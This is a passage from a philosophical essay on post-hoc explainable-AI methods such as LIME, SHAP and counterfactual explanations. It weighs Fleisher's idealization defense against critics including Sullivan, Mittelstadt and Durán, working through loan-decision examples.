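Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had already compared explanation models with scientific models and concluded that most explanation methods were a poor way to explain decisions to the people affected. They point out that Newton's physics is good enough for most engineering but inaccurate at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for example, would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Experts can use such a model safely because they know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues think people likewise need to know where an explanation model is reliable, where it fails and where its behavior is uncertain. Without this knowledge, they say, a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. In their view, researchers had generally avoided testing explanation models and working out their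 limits.

They prefer counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case that would have received a different decision. One method searches for an input $c$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - T\bigr)^2 + d(c, x)$$

Here $f$ is the black box model, $T$ is the desired output and $d(c, x)$ is the distance between $c$ and the original input $x$. The factor $\lambda$ penalizes any gap between the output and $T$, so the search is for the closest input that gets the desired result. In the loan example, the explanation might be "with a debt of 15,000 instead of 20,000, you would have received the loan". This is exactly true of the lender's model, because it comes from running that model rather than an approximation of it. It also leaves out savings without implying that they make no difference. But it describes only one alternative, which may not be the one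 the applicant cares about, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge.

Fleisher replies in a footnote that the work of Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik on idealization shows their worries about scientific models to be misplaced, though he agrees that counterfactual explanations are promising. Páez had also answered them, arguing that researchers should welcome the parallel with science because models adapted to their users offer an indirect path to understanding.

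These replies are convincing against anyone who thinks that approximate models cannot give understanding, but Mittelstadt and colleagues do not go that far. They accept that approximations can be extremely useful to people who know their limits, and that such a model can even offer more than an explanation of a single decision. They object to giving one to people who do not know its limits, and the applicant who misreads the zero for savings illustrates their concern.

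### Later defenses and a restatement

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) draws on other philosophers of science to reach a view close to Fleisher's, without citing him. Oh argues that a readable model of the world is only an approximation, so people who accept that it gives understanding have no good reason to reject an approximation of a black box. Oh adds that users must be aware of where and how the explanation departs from the truth, a condition Mittelstadt and colleagues would welcome.

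Oh is mainly interested in what scientists can learn about the world from a black box. In the paper's main example, Klein and colleagues trained models to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. The explanations led them to measure how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They found that the islets of people with diabetes were closer to fat cells. The evidence about diabetes came from these measurements rather than from the explanations.

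In 2026 Oh and Helen Jin made this limit explicit in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They borrow Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model, but not his argument about idealization. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate black box does not show that the world works as the black box does, because a model can predict the right outcomes through a different process from the one that produces them. This restricts what a scientist can infer about diabetes, but not what a loan applicant can learn about the lender's model, which is the kind of understanding Fleisher defends.

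*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2026, first circulated in 2025) also does not cite Fleisher. It quotes Páez on idealization but relies mostly on experiments with users. In one, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI system highlighted the regions that had influenced its answer than when it gave only the answer. In another, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. The second result is closer to Fleisher's claim, because that ability is part of what he means by grasping an explanation. But the paper also reports studies in which explanations made teams perform worse or made people more inclined to accept the computer's answer. The evidence supports the claim that explanations sometimes help, but does not show that they usually do.

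Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) raise a new form of the rationalization objection in *Justifiability and AI*. In their example, a black box model refuses Steve's loan application, and LIME fits a linear model to explain the refusal. The weights would be different for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. They conclude that the explanation Steve gets is a rationalization. This does not follow, since different weights can be right for different people. In the earlier loan example, an applicant with savings of 45,000 would get a positive weight for savings, because some of the samples would pass 50,000. Both that weight and the first applicant's weight of zero would correctly describe the effect of small changes in savings. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu do not cite Fleisher or discuss his argument.

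Their main argument relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. A man might donate blood only because he wants a free test for a disease he thinks he has. This motivates him but does not justify putting patients at risk. On their view, post hoc explanations are supposed to give the motivating reasons behind a black box's decision but cannot, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out for themselves. They think a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why the ranking is fair, and that people can trust a reliable model nobody can explain if it has a good justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that justification serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency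 does.

This is plausible for the kidney patient, who mainly needs to know whether the ranking is fair. It is less helpful to an applicant who wants a loan next year. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money. That is a good justification, but the manager's real worry is how the change would affect their own job, so finding the money would not change their mind. Similarly, a lender could justify a refusal by pointing to a low income, but if the model had refused the loan for some other reason, earning more would not help the applicant.

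## Telling a useful simplification from a misleading one

Fleisher ends his defense by addressing the worry that, because nobody fully understands how a deep network works, nobody can know whether an explanation model has captured a real causal pattern or is just a plausible story. He answers that scientists are in roughly the same position, since they can understand the evolution of bats, subatomic particles or the climate only through imperfect models. They trust a model if it fits the observations, predicts well, explains a lot and has virtues such as simplicity. Fleisher wants people to judge explanation models in the same way. In one respect this is easier, because anyone with access to a black box can experiment on it, whereas climate scientists can't run controlled experiments on the global climate.

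Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that there is no objection in principle to simplification, but they point out that physicists and economists choose what to leave out of their models, so they have a reasonable idea of how much it matters. With a deep network, people have no "independent grip" on what they are simplifying, and they cannot tell when the features an explanation model ignores will become important. Knoks and Raleigh think researchers still need a principled way to tell useful simplifications from oversimplifications, and they doubt that asking laypeople could provide one.

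Running a network more times can help people understand it somewhat better. For a loan application with three figures, a patient person could test the network with savings at every level. But a photograph divided into 100 patches has about $10^{30}$ combinations of visible and grayed-out patches, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán is more pessimistic in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021). As Knoks and Raleigh report, Durán compares typical post hoc explanations with Ptolemy's account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, but the circles do not exist. This is a problem for Fleisher's answer, which relies partly on predictive success. Durán thinks an explanation model can explain a black box only if the two have some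 formal connection, such as a shared structure, and complains that nobody says what that connection is. Knoks and Raleigh add that similarities are easy to find, so someone also has to say which ones count.

The comparison with Ptolemy is a little unfair to LIME, because Ptolemy could only observe the planets, whereas LIME changes the network's inputs and records how the outputs change. LIME can therefore be right about the effect of raising an applicant's income even if nothing inside the network resembles a linear sum. But it is no better a guide to the inside of the network than Ptolemy's model was to the structure of the solar system.

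Whether this matters depends on what an explanation must describe. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the relevant processes behind a prediction. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues instead explore how to build a scientific theory of a black box using Bas van Fraassen's ideas. Van Fraassen holds that a good theory must fit what people can observe but need not be true of the rest.

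### When methods disagree

Fleisher draws on two studies when he concedes that current methods may rarely succeed. In one, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

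The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Besides LIME, they used KernelSHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the features. The other four methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

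LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, where they shared 95% of their top patches. But both methods hide patches and fit a linear model to the results, so they could easily make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, or on intuition. Fourteen had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the black box, which is close to what Fleisher recommends.

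Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income minus debt, and one applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 20 (in thousands, as before). A method that reports the effect of an extra thousand will rate income and debt as equally important. A method that multiplies this effect by the applicant's own figures will rate income as more than twice as important. Methods can even disagree about whether a feature helps or hurts the applicant, since an income of 45 counts in their favor compared with no income but against them compared with an average income of 60. Krishna and colleagues found that some gradient methods disagreed strongly even about logistic regression, a model simple enough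 to read directly, so the opacity of neural networks cannot be the only cause of disagreement.

Fleisher gave several talks on this problem between November 2022 and June 2025, but his 2026 CV lists no published or forthcoming paper on it. The abstract of his April 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, says that treating explanations as idealized models can "partially alleviate" the problem. He had already said in *Idealization and Explainable AI* that the choice of method should depend on the black box and the audience, so he probably argues that methods can simplify the same black box in different ways for different purposes. This would deal with the two rankings of income and debt, if users know which question each ranking answers.

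It would not help when a method gives different results each time it is run. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP when the same explanation was repeated. Patel also found that grouping ages into ranges barely changed the ranking of features and left the top three the same, which suggests that people can rely more on the order of the bars in a chart than on their exact lengths.

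The other study Fleisher cites, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), showed that the owner of a biased classifier can deliberately make its explanations look innocent. The study's classifiers decided real cases purely by race or gender. Yet LIME named some other feature as the most important in every test case on two datasets and in 91% of cases on a third, of loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool, but it too usually ranked another feature first. The comparison with science is weaker here, because nobody designs a gas to mislead the scientists who model it. A regulator cannot treat an innocent-looking explanation from a lender as proof that the lender's model does not discriminate.

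### Sullivan's framework

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher who wrote with Khalifa on idealization, accepts that an explanation can be partly false without being bad. In *SIDEs* (2024), she asks how researchers can separate successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. One of her examples is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modelers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometers, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. People wanted to know who was responsible for the pollution, and the simplification put too much of the blame on farms. The modelers later removed it.

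Sullivan's framework has four stages:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or helping someone reverse it.
- **Idealization practice:** what kinds of distortion the method uses, and why they suit the purpose.
- **Ideals and rules:** which values govern the practice, and what test shows that a model lives up to them.
- **Explanation to users:** whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

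An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. Sullivan's working hypothesis is that methods like LIME follow Strevens's practice of distorting only what makes no difference, and she suggests rules for testing it. Let $b$ be the black box model, $e$ the explanation model, $X$ the features of the case, and $I_e$ the features that $e$ treats as irrelevant.

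$$\text{Map:}\quad b(x) = e(x)\ \text{ for every input } x$$

$$\text{Elimination:}\quad b(X - Y) = b(X)\ \text{ for every set } Y \text{ of features in } I_e$$

Map requires the two models to give the same output for every input. Elimination requires the decision to stay the same when someone removes features that the explanation lists as irrelevant. Sullivan also considers requiring a rule to hold only with a certain probability. She cites a test in which the best method matched the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse.

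### The rules applied to the loan

LIME gave the refused applicant's savings of 5 a weight of zero. The lender's model still refuses the loan if the savings are set to zero, so the explanation passes the elimination test. But removing a feature means replacing its value with another, and savings of 60 would have reversed the decision. A researcher who uses this test therefore has to say which value to put in.

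The same explanation fails as a map of the loan decisions. An applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 20 and savings of 60 would get the loan, but the linear model predicts a refusal.

An applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 20 and savings of 80 qualifies on both grounds (income minus debt of at least 30, and savings of at least 50). If LIME again changes each figure by up to 10, the lender's model approves every sample, and LIME gives all three figures a weight of zero. Setting any one figure to zero doesn't change the decision, because the applicant still qualifies on at least one ground. But if both income and savings are set to zero, the lender's model refuses the loan, so the explanation fails elimination.

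| Applicant | LIME's weights | Agreement on the samples | Elimination | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (45, 20, 5) | Income and debt count, savings zero | Over 99% | Passes | Fails |
| Approved (80, 20, 80) | All zero | 100% | Fails | Fails |

The approved applicant's explanation is perfectly faithful locally, but it doesn't show why they got the loan. Checking faithfulness would never reveal this problem, which is a good reason to test elimination as well. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did so.

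Map is a less useful rule. Sullivan, like Rudin, cautions that two models can agree without using the same features. Requiring map would also rule out every explanation model that anyone needs, much as the rationalization objection does.

### Does LIME only aim at idealization?

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME aim at, not that they succeed. She is right, since Fleisher's three signs follow from LIME's design. But her finding that these methods often fail depends partly on holding them to Strevens's standard. Fleisher's third sign, focus on one causal pattern, comes from Potochnik, who allows a model to distort real difference-makers outside the pattern of interest. By Potochnik's standard, the explanation given to the refused applicant can acceptably assign zero to savings if the applicant wants to know about small changes.

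LIME's explanation for the approved applicant fails even Potochnik's more permissive standard. The zeros in the explanation correctly indicate that no small change would have led to a rejection, which might reassure someone whose income is about to fall slightly. But someone who asks why they were approved wants to know about income, debt and savings, and the explanation leaves out all three. Only tests of particular explanations can show how often LIME fails this standard.

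An explanation can pass these tests and still mislead its audience. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, Sullivan worries about lay users, who, unlike physicists using the ideal gas law, cannot tell where an explanation idealizes. She wants user studies to check whether people understand an explanation's limits. For the refused loan, researchers could show applicants the chart and ask whether savings of 60,000 would have changed the decision. If most said no, the explanation would have misled them, even if the linear model fitted well.

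### Using several models together

Sullivan's main remedy is to use several models, each for a different purpose. Chemists use both the valence bond model and the molecular orbital model of chemical bonds, although their assumptions are incompatible. Researchers could likewise use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together, each to explain a different aspect of the black box. This would also make deception harder, because Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

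This could help with the approved applicant's case. Suppose SHAP compares this applicant with the refused one. It replaces the refused applicant's figures with the approved applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and credits each figure with the change it causes. Changing either income or savings is enough to get the loan approved, so whichever changes first gets all the credit. Debt is the same for both applicants, so it gets none. On average, income and savings each get half the credit, which is a sensible division that LIME's zeros didn't provide.

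The results are hard to combine. Averaging LIME's zeros with SHAP's halves would give income and savings a quarter each, which answers neither method's question. Keeping the results separate and labelling each with the question it answers would be better, but this does not settle what to do when two methods give different answers to the same question. Sullivan says that researchers need a rule for weighing conflicting models but does not offer one. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed already used several methods, so what they lack is such a rule. Sullivan also warns that several explanations at once can confuse people, so using several methods may suit engineers who audit a model better than loan applicants.

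### What a refused applicant is owed

Fleisher says a person refused a loan is owed the true reason. If a lender says the applicant's income was too low but the decision depended on something else, the lender has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation. This requirement is in tension with his defense of explanations that are partly false.

Fleisher can allow falsehoods in the explanation model, but he has to be much stricter about what lenders say based on it. Lenders would have to tell applicants only the true parts, such as that 5,000 less debt would have secured the loan, or that savings made no difference within a stated range.

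Even a true account of what drove the decision may not be a reason in the sense Fleisher needs. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that giving reasons means answering questions about why a decision-maker acted, and that this assumes someone with recognizable concerns and beliefs. Black boxes do not meet this condition, so the paper recommends treating the outputs of post hoc methods as causal explanations. It warns that people who take these outputs for reasons may expect too much of them. This fits Fleisher's account fairly well. LIME can help show that income affected the decision, but the lender has to say why income should affect it.

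Advice about how to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse, has another purpose and needs different idealizations. If an applicant's gender had affected the decision most, useful advice would leave it out, because the applicant cannot act on it. Sullivan thinks this omission is legitimate if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision. By Fleisher's standard, the lender would still owe the applicant the true reason, which would expose discrimination.

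Good advice also depends on facts about the applicant's life that experiments on the lender's model cannot reveal. The refused applicant needed another 5,000 of income. But if the better-paid job required a car and they borrowed 5,000 to buy it, the lender's model would still reject them because of the added debt. Sullivan says that advice of this kind needs a causal model of how the features affect one another in the world, and that most methods do not try to build one. This is a problem for Fleisher, who defends LIME's focus on small changes partly because it helps people get a better decision next time.

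### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Scientists who explain a black box often hope to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test* (2025), distinguish understanding how a model works from understanding what it has learned from its data. They argue that post hoc methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding as part of a wider research process, and that researchers should make those methods' outputs testable.

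Oh and Jin's argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* shows why the wider process matters. Scientists check a black box's predictions against what happens, and an explanation against the black box, but neither check compares how the black box works with how the world works. Research that traces the circuits inside a network can reveal much more about the network than LIME does, but it also does not show that anything in the world works like those circuits.

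Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can at most suggest how a phenomenon might work. These suggestions count as serious hypotheses only if existing theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or the prospect of an experiment supports them. However, they accept that a good track record can be enough support for predictions.

This distinction also applies to Fleisher's own example of a proper explanation, in which a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, "which indicates they would risk default". Experiments on the lender's model can show that income affected the decision. The lender needs repayment records to show that low income indicates a risk of default, and LIME adds no further evidence of that. Neither the experiments nor the records show that low income causes defaults, since insecure jobs might both lower people's incomes and make them miss payments.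 This matters to a lender who hopes to prevent defaults by helping borrowers earn more, though not to an applicant who wants to reapply.
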